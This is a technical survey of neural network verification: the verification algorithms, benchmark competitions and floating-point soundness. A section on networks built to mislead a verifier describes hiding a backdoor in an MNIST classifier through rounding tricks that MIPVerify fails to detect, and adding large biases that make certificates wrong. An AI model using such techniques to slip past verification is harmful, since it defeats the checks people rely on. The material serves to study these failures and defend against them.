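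Verification with fixed weights takes polynomial time if the network has no nonlinear activation functions. If the weights can also vary, unknown weights multiply unknown neuron values, and Wurm proves that the problem becomes as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution.

### What makes a query slow

NP-hardness doesn't predict how long a particular query will take. The radius is a better guide, as Reluplex's proofs for a collision-avoidance network showed. In the example network, both ReLUs are inactive throughout a region of radius 0.1 around the input (0.2, 0.5), so a verifier doesn't need to split either one into cases. At radius 0.2, both are unstable, and a verifier may have to consider up to four cases.

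Training also has a large effect. In *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018) trained MNIST networks to be easier to verify and checked them with MIPVerify at radius 0.1. They started with adversarial training and added one measure at a time.

| Training | Accuracy | Images proved robust | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
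| Adversarial training | 99.17% | 19.00% | 2,970 |
| + penalty on large weights | 99.00% | 82.17% | 22.0 |
| + small weights set to zero | 98.99% | 89.13% | 11.7 |
| + some ReLUs pruned | 98.94% | 91.58% | 6.4 |

The time limit was an hour per image for the first network, which was tested on only 100 images, and two minutes for the others. The first network's 19% therefore mainly reflects how hard it was to verify, and it may have been robust on many more images.

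Xiao and colleagues then added a penalty for unstable ReLUs. If l and u are the lower and upper bounds on a neuron's weighted sum, the penalty is −tanh(1 + l·u). For an unstable neuron with l = −1 and u = 2 it is 0.76, and for a stable one with l = 1 and u = 2 it is about −1. Gradient descent can reduce this penalty, unlike a plain count of unstable neurons. The penalty made verification another 4 to 13 times faster. At radius 0.1, MIPVerify proved 94.33% of the images robust, in about half a second each. On CIFAR-10 photographs, with changes of up to eight of the 255 colour levels, it proved only 20.27% robust.

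Recent verifiers finish most queries of moderate size. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gave the verifier α,β-CROWN 45 seconds of branch and bound per robustness query. About 1% of the queries timed out on MNIST and CIFAR-10, 1.6% on German traffic signs and 5% on TaxiNet, a network for guiding aircraft on the ground.

To find out why some queries still time out, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, proposed five measures of difficulty. They can be calculated by hand for the example network at radius 0.25:

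| Measure | Example network |
|---|---|
| Smallest margin found by sampling | 0.1, if the samples include a worst point |
| Gap between that margin and the interval bound, relative to the margin | (0.1 + 0.4)/0.1 = 5 |
| Share of unstable ReLUs | 100% |
| Logarithm of the number of different gradients found | log 4 ≈ 1.39 |
| Effective number of inputs that the margin depends on, averaged over the region | 1.25 |

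The last measure is the square of the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, divided by the sum of the entries' squares. It is 1 if the margin depends on a single input and 2 if the margin depends equally on two.

Troxell and colleagues tested five leading verifiers on 225 queries they constructed to be robust, and on two existing benchmarks. The share of unstable ReLUs had little effect on timeouts when the margin depended on few inputs. Other measures explained some of the hardest cases. In 16 queries on fully connected MNIST networks, the relative gap was at least 200,000. In seven queries from the other benchmark, the margin effectively depended on more than 1,000 inputs, and at most two of the five verifiers could prove each one.

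The difficulty of a query also depends on the verifier. One group of 14 queries used pairs of unstable ReLUs in which at least one is always active, so a verifier that treats the two separately considers the impossible case where both are inactive. PyRAT proved all 14, in 21 seconds on average, while Marabou proved two within the ten-minute limit.

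## How current verifiers combine case splitting with bound computation

Reluplex and the mixed-integer verifiers came out of different research communities, and their developers disagreed about which could handle larger networks. Bunel and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that both follow the same procedure, branch and bound, and differ only in how they carry out its steps. The strongest verifiers of 2026 still use branch and bound. The main change is that they compute bounds by passing linear inequalities through the network's layers, which graphics processors (GPUs) do very fast, instead of solving linear programs.

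### The common procedure

Bunel and colleagues first reduce every query to the sign of a single number by adding layers to the network so that its one output is positive wherever the property holds. For local robustness, this output is the margin. With ten labels, the margin is the smallest of nine score differences, which a max-pooling layer can compute. One search therefore covers all the wrong labels, whereas Reluplex needed a separate query for each.

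As in the mixed-integer search, the verifier keeps splitting the query into subproblems and drops each one whose lower bound on the output is positive. If none are left, the property holds. It also searches each subproblem for an input with an output of 0 or less, which is a counterexample and ends the search. To implement this, a developer has to decide which subproblem to take next, how to split it and how to compute the lower bound.

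In Bunel and colleagues' account, Reluplex takes subproblems in no particular order and splits the ReLUs that it has repaired too often. Its repairs are a search for a counterexample. To bound a subproblem, it replaces each unstable ReLU with three inequalities, where u is the upper bound on the weighted sum z:

h ≥ z

h ≥ 0

h ≤ u

Planet, an SMT-based verifier that Rüdiger Ehlers published in the same year, splits on ReLUs in the same way but has a tighter third inequality, which also uses the lower bound l:

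h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The inequalities now enclose a triangle, the smallest convex shape that contains the graph of the ReLU between l and u. MIPVerify's mixed-integer encoding produces the same triangle when its binary variables can take fractional values.

Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, use a small network that shows how much the third inequality matters. Its output is

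y = −ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(−x1 − x2)

for inputs between −2 and 2, and the property to prove is y > −5. Both weighted sums lie between −4 and 4. Reluplex's inequalities allow both neurons to output 4 at once, which gives a lower bound of −8. Under Planet's inequality, the outputs are at most (z + 4)/2 and (−z + 4)/2, where z = x1 + x2. These limits add up to 4 for every z, so the lower bound is −4, which is the true minimum and proves the property without a split. (Reluplex's derived bounds can also settle this query. An output of −5 or less would require both neurons to be active, but their weighted sums have opposite signs.)

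Planet had no rule for choosing which ReLU to split, and it did not report a counterexample until it had fixed the state of every ReLU. Bunel and colleagues combined the better parts of the existing methods and added new splitting rules, which made verification up to almost 100 times faster.

Splitting the input region is an alternative to splitting ReLUs, but *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) describes it as inefficient when the network has many inputs. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, splits the input region on small problems and splits ReLUs on larger networks. CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, does both at once.

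The framework covers only two of the four formulations. Bunel and colleagues class DLV, the exhaustive search by Huang and colleagues, as unsound, meaning it can refute a property but not prove one.

### Carrying linear bounds through the layers

Bunel and colleagues identified the time spent on linear programs as a bottleneck that could grow considerably with the size of the network. Bound propagation avoids linear programs by placing each unstable ReLU between two straight lines:

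αz ≤ h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The slope α can be any number from 0 to 1. The verifier works backwards from the margin, replacing each neuron with its upper line if the neuron lowers the margin and its lower line if the neuron raises it. When it reaches the inputs, it has a linear function that is never above the true margin. It finds the smallest value of this function in an L∞ region by setting each input to whichever of its two limits gives the lower result.

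In the example network at radius 0.25, both weighted sums lie between −0.5 and 0.5, and both neurons lower the margin. Their upper lines are (z + 0.5)/2, with z1 = a − b and z2 = a + b, so

margin ≥ 0.6 − (a − b + 0.5)/2 − (a + b + 0.5)/2 = 0.1 − a

The changes to x2 cancel out. At a = 0.25 the bound is −0.15, compared with −0.4 from interval arithmetic. The mixed-integer program's LP relaxation gave the same bound of −0.15, but this method needed only a few lines of arithmetic.

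The lower lines are not used in this example, but in deeper networks the choice of α matters. Suppose z lies between −1 and 2, and a later layer computes h − 0.5z. The true minimum is 0. The bound is −1 with α = 0, −0.5 with α = 1, and 0 with α = 0.5. The best slope for one neuron depends on the layers after it, so verifiers adjust all the slopes together, using gradient ascent to raise the bound much as training uses gradients to reduce the loss. Any slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so they can stop at any time.

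These calculations are mostly matrix multiplications, which GPUs do quickly. A GPU applies the same operation to thousands of numbers at once, so a verifier can stack hundreds or thousands of subproblems and bound them all in one pass. The simplex method does not fit this pattern, because each pivot depends on the result of the one before and different subproblems need different pivots.

PyRAT and CORA use a related technique based on zonotopes. A zonotope expresses each neuron's value as a centre plus multiples of variables that range from −1 to 1. Because the neurons share these variables, the verifier tracks how their values depend on each other. Each unstable ReLU adds a new variable for the error of its linear approximation. For the example network, the standard zonotope for a ReLU also gives a bound of −0.15.

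### Marabou

Katz and colleagues released Marabou in 2019 as the successor to Reluplex. Like Reluplex, it uses the simplex method, allows ReLU conditions to be violated temporarily, and splits into cases on ReLUs that repeated repairs fail to fix. It added direct support for other piecewise linear functions, such as max-pooling, and layer-by-layer bound computation. To use several processors, Marabou can divide the input region into parts, solve them separately, and further divide any part that takes too long.

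Repairing one ReLU at a time can break others. Marabou 2.0, from 2024, can instead add up the errors of all the ReLUs and try to reduce the total. A ReLU's error is the smaller of two distances: how far h is from 0, its value if the neuron is inactive, and how far h is from z, its value if the neuron is active. For a neuron with z = −1 and h = 2, these distances are 2 and 3, so the error is 2.

Once the solver has chosen a state for every neuron, the total error is a linear expression. A linear program can then minimize it. If the minimum is 0, all the ReLU conditions hold and the solver has found a counterexample. Otherwise, the solver changes the chosen state of some neurons and tries again, and after enough failures it splits a ReLU. Marabou 2.0 can also replace its own simplex code with Gurobi, which the mixed-integer verifiers use too.

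### NeuralSAT

NeuralSAT, by Hai Duong, ThanhVu Nguyen and colleagues, divides the work between a Boolean engine and a theory solver, as SMT solvers do. The Boolean engine chooses the neurons' states. The theory solver bounds the network's outputs by abstraction and uses Gurobi for linear programs, instead of using Reluplex's extended simplex method.

It also makes more use of failed cases. Suppose the engine has fixed the states of eight neurons and the theory solver rules out a counterexample. If this conclusion depends only on neuron 2 being active and neuron 5 inactive, NeuralSAT can add a clause to the formula:

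neuron 2 is inactive, or neuron 5 is active

The clause rules out a quarter of all combinations of neuron states, because it applies whatever states the other neurons are in. Plain branch and bound would close only the current case. If the engine makes neuron 2 active again elsewhere in the search, the clause fixes the state of neuron 5 without a split. This technique, conflict-driven clause learning, is standard in solvers for Boolean formulas.

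### α,β-CROWN

α,β-CROWN, which a team led from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign maintains, makes bound propagation the core of the search. It kept the ReLU splits and the triangle of the earlier verifiers and replaced the linear program that they solved for each subproblem. The α in its name refers to the adjustable slopes, and the β to multipliers that account for splits.

After a split, the verifier knows the sign of a weighted sum, but a simple pass through the layers doesn't use this information fully. Suppose the lower bound works out as 0.1 + z, where z can range from −1 to 1, in a case that assumes z ≥ 0. The pass would set z to −1 and return −0.9. But if z is not negative, then for any β ≥ 0

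0.1 + z ≥ 0.1 + z − βz

With β = 1, the right-hand side is 0.1, so this case needs no further splitting. α,β-CROWN adjusts the multipliers and the slopes together by gradient ascent. Completeness also requires the multipliers. Even when every ReLU has a fixed state and the network is therefore linear, a bound computed without them would still include inputs that contradict those states.

For the example network at radius 0.25, the propagated bounds match those in the mixed-integer search, so the proof again ends with three cases.

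Clip-and-Verify, added in 2025, can avoid even these splits by removing the part of the region that a bound has already proved safe and computing tighter bounds for the rest. The first bound, 0.1 − a, is positive for every a below 0.1, so only inputs with a between 0.1 and 0.25 remain. In this strip, both weighted sums are at least −0.15 instead of −0.5, which tightens the upper lines and raises the lower bound on the margin to about −0.015. As a function of a, the new bound is positive wherever a is below 0.24, so only the strip from 0.24 to 0.25 remains. Recomputing the bound there gives about 0.09, which completes the proof. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, this clipping can reduce the problem size and running time by more than half when verifying that a neural controller is stable.

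α,β-CROWN also borrows cutting planes from integer programming. Like the inequalities that Anderson and colleagues added to their mixed-integer programs, these exclude impossible values from the relaxation. One source of cuts, BICCOS, uses the cases that the search has already closed. If d is 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one, the clause in the NeuralSAT example becomes

d2 ≤ d5

SMT and optimization methods thus now learn from failed cases in the same way. The inequality can be slightly stronger than the clause because it also limits fractional values of d2 and d5, which tightens the relaxation before either neuron's state is fixed.

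On smaller networks, α,β-CROWN still uses a mixed-integer program like MIPVerify's, but takes the limits l and u for each neuron from bound propagation.

For activation functions other than ReLU, α,β-CROWN splits a neuron's input range at a chosen point. For example, splitting a sigmoid's input range of [−4, 4] at zero lets straight lines fit the curve more closely on each half. Each half is still curved, unlike the two pieces of a ReLU split at zero, so further splits may be necessary.

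### The competitions of 2026 and 2025

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* compares 13 verifiers from 11 teams. The regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 queries in total, and the extended track had six more benchmarks. A correct answer earned 10 points, a wrong one cost 150, and a timeout counted as 0. The organisers gave no bonus for speed. They scaled the points so that the best verifier on each benchmark scored 100, which makes 2,400 the maximum for the regular track. The top nine were:

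| | Verifier | Score | Properties proved | Violations found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 |
| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 |
| 6 | CORA | 1,055.5 | 878 | 898 |
| 7 | Bright | 1,000.5 | 1,026 | 1,022 |
| 8 | n2v | 984.5 | 632 | 1,045 |
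| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 |

α,β-CROWN settled 94% of the queries. The top eight all ran on a machine with a GPU, although NNV used it for only one of its methods.

Vibecheck, a new verifier, came second. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. It combines most of the techniques described here, including zonotopes, adjustable slopes, mixed-integer programming and branch and bound on a GPU. It gave no wrong answers and beat verifiers that research groups had been developing for years.

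SuperSimple makes no case splits, so comparing it with α,β-CROWN shows how much splitting contributes. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University wrote SuperSimple as a baseline that runs an attack and then tries bound propagation with adjustable slopes. It found 85% as many violations as α,β-CROWN but proved only 27% as many properties. Part of this gap arises because the designers of several image benchmarks had removed queries that simple bound propagation could prove. The collision-avoidance benchmark had no such filter, and SuperSimple proved 54 of its properties while α,β-CROWN proved 139.

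The penalty for wrong answers affected the ranking. On a benchmark of sentence classifiers, NeuralSAT answered 963 of 1,080 queries correctly, but 86 penalties left it with −3,270 points and a score of 0. Without the penalties, it would have finished just ahead of PyRAT.

In 2025, eight teams entered and one withdrew. There were 16 regular benchmarks and nine extended ones, with the same points for right and wrong answers. The ranking was α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, PyRAT, CORA, NNV, nnenum and SobolBox. Marabou was not ranked in either year.

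The share of queries that the top four settled in 2026 varied widely between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Queries | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT | NeuralSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 100% | 100% | 97% | 89% |
| Small images, fully connected | 0.6–1.1 million | 180 | 84% | 84% | 83% | 84% |
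| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 80% | 79% | 60% | 69% |
| TinyImageNet photographs | 3.6 million | 200 | 89% | 89% | 55% | 68% |
| VGG16 | 138 million | 18 | 100% | 89% | 83% | 83% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 62% | 56% | 35% | 32% |
| Traffic signs, binarised networks | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 80% | 49% | 2% | – |

On the traffic-sign networks, the verifiers found violations but proved no properties. These networks restrict weights or activations to −1 and 1, so a neuron's output can jump between two values, and linear bounds approximate such jumps poorly.

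Another benchmark in the regular track consists of logical formulas with up to 100 variables, translated into networks much as in Katz and colleagues' proof of NP-hardness. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright each solved all 100 queries, so networks like those in the hardness proof can be manageable at this size.

The hardest queries for fully trained image classifiers came from networks trained to be provably robust. Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six such networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, and 5% of the runs timed out. The timeouts make it impossible to tell which of two CIFAR-10 classifiers, one a wider version of the other, is more robust. The verifier proved 66.04% of the images robust for the narrower network and 60.28% for the wider one, but 6.58% and 14.33% of the runs timed out, so the true figures could be as high as 72.62% and 74.61%.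 Even on the 60 queries that Kaulen selected for the competition, the best verifier settled only 63%.

### Collision avoidance in 2017 and 2026

The ACAS Xu networks give the most direct comparison with 2017. Katz and colleagues spent 109.6 hours on property 1, and four of the 45 networks still timed out. In 2026, PyRAT proved it for all 45 networks in between 1.1 and 2.8 seconds each, a little over a minute in total. For the properties that apply to one network each, the times were:

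| Property | Reluplex, 2017 | Vibecheck, 2026 | PyRAT, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.4 hours | 5.9 seconds | 3.2 seconds |
| 6 | 50.1 hours | 8.4 seconds | 10.3 seconds |
| 7 | timeout | 1.5 seconds | 1.8 seconds |
| 8 | 11.1 hours | 1.3 seconds | 1.4 seconds |
| 9 | 27.7 hours | 4.8 seconds | 2.1 seconds |
| 10 | 5.5 hours | 4.6 seconds | 1.6 seconds |

Property 7, which Reluplex could not settle, turned out to be false. α,β-CROWN found a violation in 0.37 seconds.

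These times exclude each program's start-up, which took between 1 and 11 seconds. Hardware explains only part of the gain. The verifier nnenum, which ran on 64 virtual processors without a GPU, proved property 6 in 36.4 seconds, almost 5,000 times faster than Reluplex. Using 64 processors instead of one can explain a factor of at most 64. The remaining factor of about 77 is more than faster processors could plausibly provide, so much of it must come from better algorithms.

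### The size of networks that verifiers can handle

VGG16, with 138 million parameters, is the largest network in the 2026 competition. In 2017, DLV could search only a small fraction of the dimensions in one of VGG16's layers. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties in the benchmark, which cover changes to anything from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. The benchmark contains only selected queries, so it does not measure the share of ordinary images for which VGG16 is provably robust.

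The number of parameters can also be a misleading measure of how hard a network is to verify. Five verifiers solved every query in another benchmark that includes networks with up to 67 million parameters, but these networks have only two inputs and most of their weights are zero. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each settled 20 of 21 queries on image-generating networks, some of them transformers, with up to 68 million parameters, but only five inputs could vary.

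Transformers with full images as input are much harder to verify. They multiply neuron values together and use functions such as softmax, so splitting into two linear cases is not enough. The vision transformers in the competition have two or three layers and use a simpler component in place of the standard layer normalisation. They classify only about 60% of unchanged CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, and each input value could change by at most one colour level out of 255. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 properties within the 100-second limit for each.

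The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 queries. This is weak evidence of a large advance, because the benchmark's designers had removed most queries with known adversarial examples, leaving few chances to catch a false proof. ACT also settled only a quarter of the queries on CIFAR-100, where α,β-CROWN settled 80%.

The sentence-classifier benchmark comes closest to verifying language models, but it covers only a small classifier. A separate model, Sentence-BERT, turns each sentence into a vector. The classifier has one hidden layer of 128 ReLUs and takes a 30-dimensional version of this vector as input. For each sentence, the input region is a box around the vectors of several rewordings, so a proof doesn't cover rewordings whose vectors fall outside the box. Even for these tiny networks, 662 of the 1,080 properties were false.

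Large deployed models are far beyond this scale. Kimi K2, an open-weight language model from 2025, has about a trillion parameters, roughly 13 million times as many as the larger of the two vision transformers. NeuralSAT's developers have begun work on bounds for GPT-type models under the name ZonoGPT. But in the 2026 competition, complete verifiers still failed on more than a third of queries about transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters.

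## Rounding errors, solver faults and checkable proofs

The soundness proofs for Reluplex and the mixed-integer encoding assume exact real arithmetic. But most verifiers and nearly all networks compute with floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits. Rounding in the verifier or the network, or a bug in the verifier, can make a "robust" verdict wrong.

### How rounding changes a label

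A computer that keeps only three significant digits can give the example network's input the wrong label. At radius 0.299 the network is robust, with a smallest margin of 0.002. One input with this margin is (0.799, 0.497), where h1 = 0.302 and h2 = 0.296. The three-digit computer adds x1 and x2 first and rounds the sum from 1.296 to 1.30. Subtracting 1 gives h2 = 0.30, so the computed margin is −0.002 and the label is B.

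If the program computes x1 + (x2 − 1) instead, it gets 0.799 − 0.503 = 0.296, with no rounding, and the label is A. Two programs that implement the same network can therefore give the same input different labels.

Networks usually run with 32-bit numbers, which keep about seven significant digits, so the rounding errors are much smaller. Complete verifiers are the most vulnerable to these errors because they accept every region whose smallest margin is positive, however tiny.

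### The safeguards of 2017

Reluplex checks for accumulated rounding errors every 5,000 pivots. It puts the current values of the non-basic variables into the equations of the initial tableau, recalculates the basic variables and adds up the differences from their stored values. If the total exceeds 10⁻⁶, it rebuilds the current equations from the initial ones in a short series of pivots, which adds less rounding error than the long series it replaces. Most of the experiments needed no more than two rebuilds.

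The rebuild limits the drift in the equations, but it also uses floating-point numbers, and Katz and colleagues state that it does not guarantee soundness. The check also covers only values. A bound that Reluplex derives from a slightly wrong equation could exclude a real solution, and the rebuild, as they describe it, does not correct such bounds.

Lomuscio and Maganti loosen the constraints instead. They add a non-negative slack variable ε to two of the four inequalities for each ReLU:

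h ≥ z − ε

h ≤ z + M·d + ε

Gurobi minimizes the sum of the slacks, which must not exceed 10⁻⁶, or 10⁻⁴ if the inputs are binary. In the example network, the slack lets h1 + h2 reach 2δ + 10⁻⁶, so the program reports a counterexample starting at radius 0.2999995 instead of 0.3. The error is on the safe side, and running the network on the reported input usually exposes it.

Rounding errors larger than the tolerance are not covered. In the cart-pole test, one score had to exceed the other by 100, so at least one score had an absolute value of 50 or more. Neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers of that size are at least 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ apart, so rounding that score alone can cause an error of 1.9 × 10⁻⁶, almost twice the tolerance.

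### Images on the edge of robustness

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) searched systematically for wrong verdicts from MIPVerify. They took test images that MIPVerify had proved robust and darkened each one until slightly more darkening would have changed the verdict. They then used the verifier to find an image in the region with nearly the smallest margin, and randomly changed its pixels by up to 2 × 10⁻⁷. Such changes barely affect the exact margin but alter the rounding errors.

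Researchers tried 32 images from each of two datasets with five ways of computing convolutions in PyTorch, a widely used software library. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found an adversarial example that MIPVerify had ruled out.

| Convolution method | MNIST, out of 32 | CIFAR-10, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| Processor, default | 3 | 12 |
| GPU, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
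| GPU, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| GPU, Winograd | 7 | 25 |

The Winograd method is faster than the others but has larger rounding errors. The figures do not show how often MIPVerify gives wrong results for ordinary images, because Jia and Rinard chose only borderline ones.

Loose bounds gave some protection against rounding errors. CROWN, an incomplete predecessor of α,β-CROWN, proved 29 of the 32 original MNIST images robust but none of the darkened ones. Jia and Rinard had to design a network specifically to get a wrong result from CROWN.

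### Networks built to mislead a verifier

An attacker who supplies the network can do much more damage. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, built a neuron whose largest value is ω + 1 − ω, with ω = 10¹⁷. The exact result is 1. But 64-bit numbers near 10¹⁷ are 16 apart, so adding 1 to 10¹⁷ gives 10¹⁷ again, and the final result is 0. The network itself gets 1 because it adds the 1 last. MIPVerify relies on an optimizer whose order of addition users cannot control, and the optimizer lost the 1. It gave the wrong verdict with all three optimizers tested, for every combination of parameters.

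Zombori and colleagues then used the neuron as a switch for a backdoor in an MNIST network that Tjeng and colleagues had verified. If the top left pixel is brighter than 0.05, the network replaces its predicted digit with the next one. A perturbation within radius 0.1 can trigger the backdoor in every test image, so none of them is robust. MIPVerify still reported that only 4.38% of the images were misclassified or had an adversarial example, the same as for the original network.

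Weights of 10¹⁷ are easy to notice, but replacing each with a chain of much smaller weights across 20 or 50 layers worked almost as well. As a defence, Zombori and colleagues changed every weight at random by up to a billionth of its value, so that the two huge weights no longer cancelled. This disabled the backdoor about half the time. In a case where the backdoor still worked, MIPVerify detected it for 98.3% of the test images. The defence did not affect the network's accuracy, but it targets this specific trick.

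Exact arithmetic in the verifier would have prevented this error, but it does not help if the rounding happens in the network. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a formally verified program that uses exact fractions to certify each input from its margin and a Lipschitz constant. For three normally trained networks, Murray found no wrong certificates for test images at the usual L2 radii. A search over other inputs found some, but only at radii of about 2 × 10⁻⁶ or less.

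Murray then added a bias of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and subtracted its effect in the output layer. Accuracy fell from 98.40% to 98.33%. Biases do not affect Lipschitz constants, so the program still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at radius 0.3. But rounding errors in the network were about a million times larger, and 24 of the certified images had an adversarial example within the radius. Similar changes to networks for Fashion-MNIST (a set of clothing images) and CIFAR-10 led to 204 and 370 wrong certificates, respectively. All three counts are lower bounds because the search was not exhaustive.

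A backdoor can also depend on where the network runs. Murray cites work on networks whose hidden behaviour appears only with a certain order of addition or numerical precision. Testing such a network on one machine may not show how it behaves on another.

### Programming errors and disputed counterexamples

In the 2023 verification competition, Marabou reported proofs for all queries on a set of vision transformers. The proofs were unsound because of a problem with an external solver. No other tool had found a counterexample, so comparing the tools' answers could not expose the error.

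In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 networks with 206 known adversarial examples that attacks do not find. They trained each network to misclassify the chosen inputs by only a small margin, since a large one would make them easier to find, and used adversarial training to remove most other adversarial examples. They then discarded the queries for which a stronger attack found an adversarial example. Any verifier that reports "robust" for a remaining query with a hidden adversarial example is wrong, and this test exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

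Troxell and colleagues found a simpler mistake in an open-source verifier while developing their own benchmark. When a query allowed several wrong labels, the verifier's mixed-integer routine could report "robust" if the last label was impossible, even when an earlier one was possible.

When tools disagree in the competition, the organisers check the counterexample by running the network on it. Before 2026, they accepted counterexamples that violated the constraints by no more than a small tolerance, so two opposite answers could both count as correct. For instance, the example network is robust at radius 0.29997. But with a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ on the inputs, the point (0.8, 0.5) counts as part of the region, and its label is B, so it would be accepted as a counterexample.

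According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the organisers now allow no tolerance on the inputs and 10⁻⁴ on the outputs. The point (0.79997, 0.5) is inside the region and has a margin of 0.00006, so a tool is not penalised for either reporting it as a counterexample or proving robustness. The organisers' run of the network also involves rounding, so the result for some borderline inputs still depends on the software version and the processor.

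### Exact arithmetic and outward rounding

Katz and colleagues decided against exact fractions because they are usually at least ten times slower, and a large network can require millions of pivots. For mixed-integer verifiers, Jia and Rinard add that each neuron's bounds would also have to be exact. Even then, the result would hold only for a network that runs in exact arithmetic, and they knew of no deep-learning library that supports this.

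Outward rounding takes less computation. The verifier rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up, so the exact value always lies between them. With three digits, the sum 1.296 becomes an interval from 1.29 to 1.30, and the margin at (0.799, 0.497) lies between −0.002 and 0.008. This interval contains both the exact margin and the one the three-digit computer calculated. Because it includes negative values, the verifier does not certify the input.

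PyRAT's developers state in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that their tool maintains floating-point soundness. Murray cites PyRAT's rounded intervals as a remedy for rounding errors in the verifier's own calculations. According to Murray, α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT, CORA, nnenum and NNV assume that both the network and the verifier use real arithmetic.

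To cover the network's rounding as well, a verifier has to bound the error of every operation the network performs. GPUPoly, part of a toolkit called ERAN, adds an allowance for each multiplication, and these allowances build up from layer to layer. Murray's method instead calculates one limit D on how far rounding can move the margin anywhere in the region. It certifies an input if

margin > Lipschitz constant × radius + D

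The table gives the percentage of test images that each tool certified and the network classified correctly. EMNIST consists of handwritten letters and digits.

| Dataset | Murray, real arithmetic | Murray, 32-bit | GPUPoly, real arithmetic | GPUPoly, 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40 | 95.31 | 97.09 | 90.46 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 79.54 | 79.08 | 49.43 | 0.02 |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95 | 27.52 | 41.26 | 0.02 |
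| EMNIST by class | 75.37 | 75.01 | 74.46 | 0.00 |
| EMNIST balanced | 71.25 | 70.06 | 54.54 | 0.00 |

GPUPoly did badly even though the L∞ regions it checked were smaller. A version modified to underestimate the rounding errors did better, but still lost most of its certificates on three of the five networks. With 64-bit numbers, neither tool lost any. Murray's program took 5 to 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop in this mode and certified nothing for the networks with the added million. Murray checked the theory with Rocq, a program for writing and checking mathematical proofs, but the certifier is separate Python code without a formal proof.

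### Making the network's arithmetic exact

A network can also be designed so that rounding errors are correctable. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting the activations to multiples of one fixed step and the weights to multiples of another. Binarised networks are an extreme case of this restriction, which makes every exact weighted sum a multiple of the product of the two steps. If the computed sum is wrong by less than half this product, rounding it to the nearest multiple restores the exact value. The results of a verifier that treats the restricted network exactly then hold for the network as it runs on any machine whose errors stay below this limit.

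General-purpose software verifiers can analyse the code of networks with ordinary floating-point weights down to the individual bits. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* tests whether this works in practice. The largest network in its benchmark has about 170,000 parameters, and the tools solved few of the queries, as Murray notes.

### Certificates from the Farkas lemma

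Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network, but users normally have to trust a "robust" verdict. Verifiers are large programs optimised for speed, so proving them correct is rarely feasible. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes the alternative, in which the verifier outputs a proof that a much simpler program checks.

The proofs rely on the Farkas lemma. If a set of linear inequalities has no solution, then some of them, multiplied by positive numbers and added together, give a contradiction such as 0 ≤ −1. The multipliers are the certificate. For a network, the proof is a tree that repeats the verifier's case splits, with one certificate at the end of each branch, as *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) explains.

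For the example network at radius 0.25, a counterexample would need h1 + h2 ≥ 0.6, or −h1 − h2 ≤ −0.6. The changes a and b to the inputs lie between −0.25 and 0.25. Three cases are enough:

| Case | Inequalities to add to −h1 − h2 ≤ −0.6 | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| h1 inactive | h1 ≤ 0; h2 ≤ 0.5 | 0 ≤ −0.1 |
| h1 active, h2 inactive | h1 − a + b ≤ 0; h2 ≤ 0; a ≤ 0.25; −b ≤ 0.25 | 0 ≤ −0.1 |
| Both active | h1 − a + b ≤ 0; h2 − a − b ≤ 0; twice a ≤ 0.25 | 0 ≤ −0.1 |

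The checker confirms that the cases cover every possibility, that each inequality follows from the network or the region, and that the variables cancel. At radius 0.3, the same sums give 0 ≤ 0, which is not a contradiction, so the checker rejects the proof.

The bound h2 ≤ 0.5 in the first case needs a separate proof step because it depends on the ReLU. The weighted sum a + b is at most 0.5, so the ReLU's output is too. *PICID* (2025) calls such a step a lemma and records both the bound it starts from and the bound it derives.

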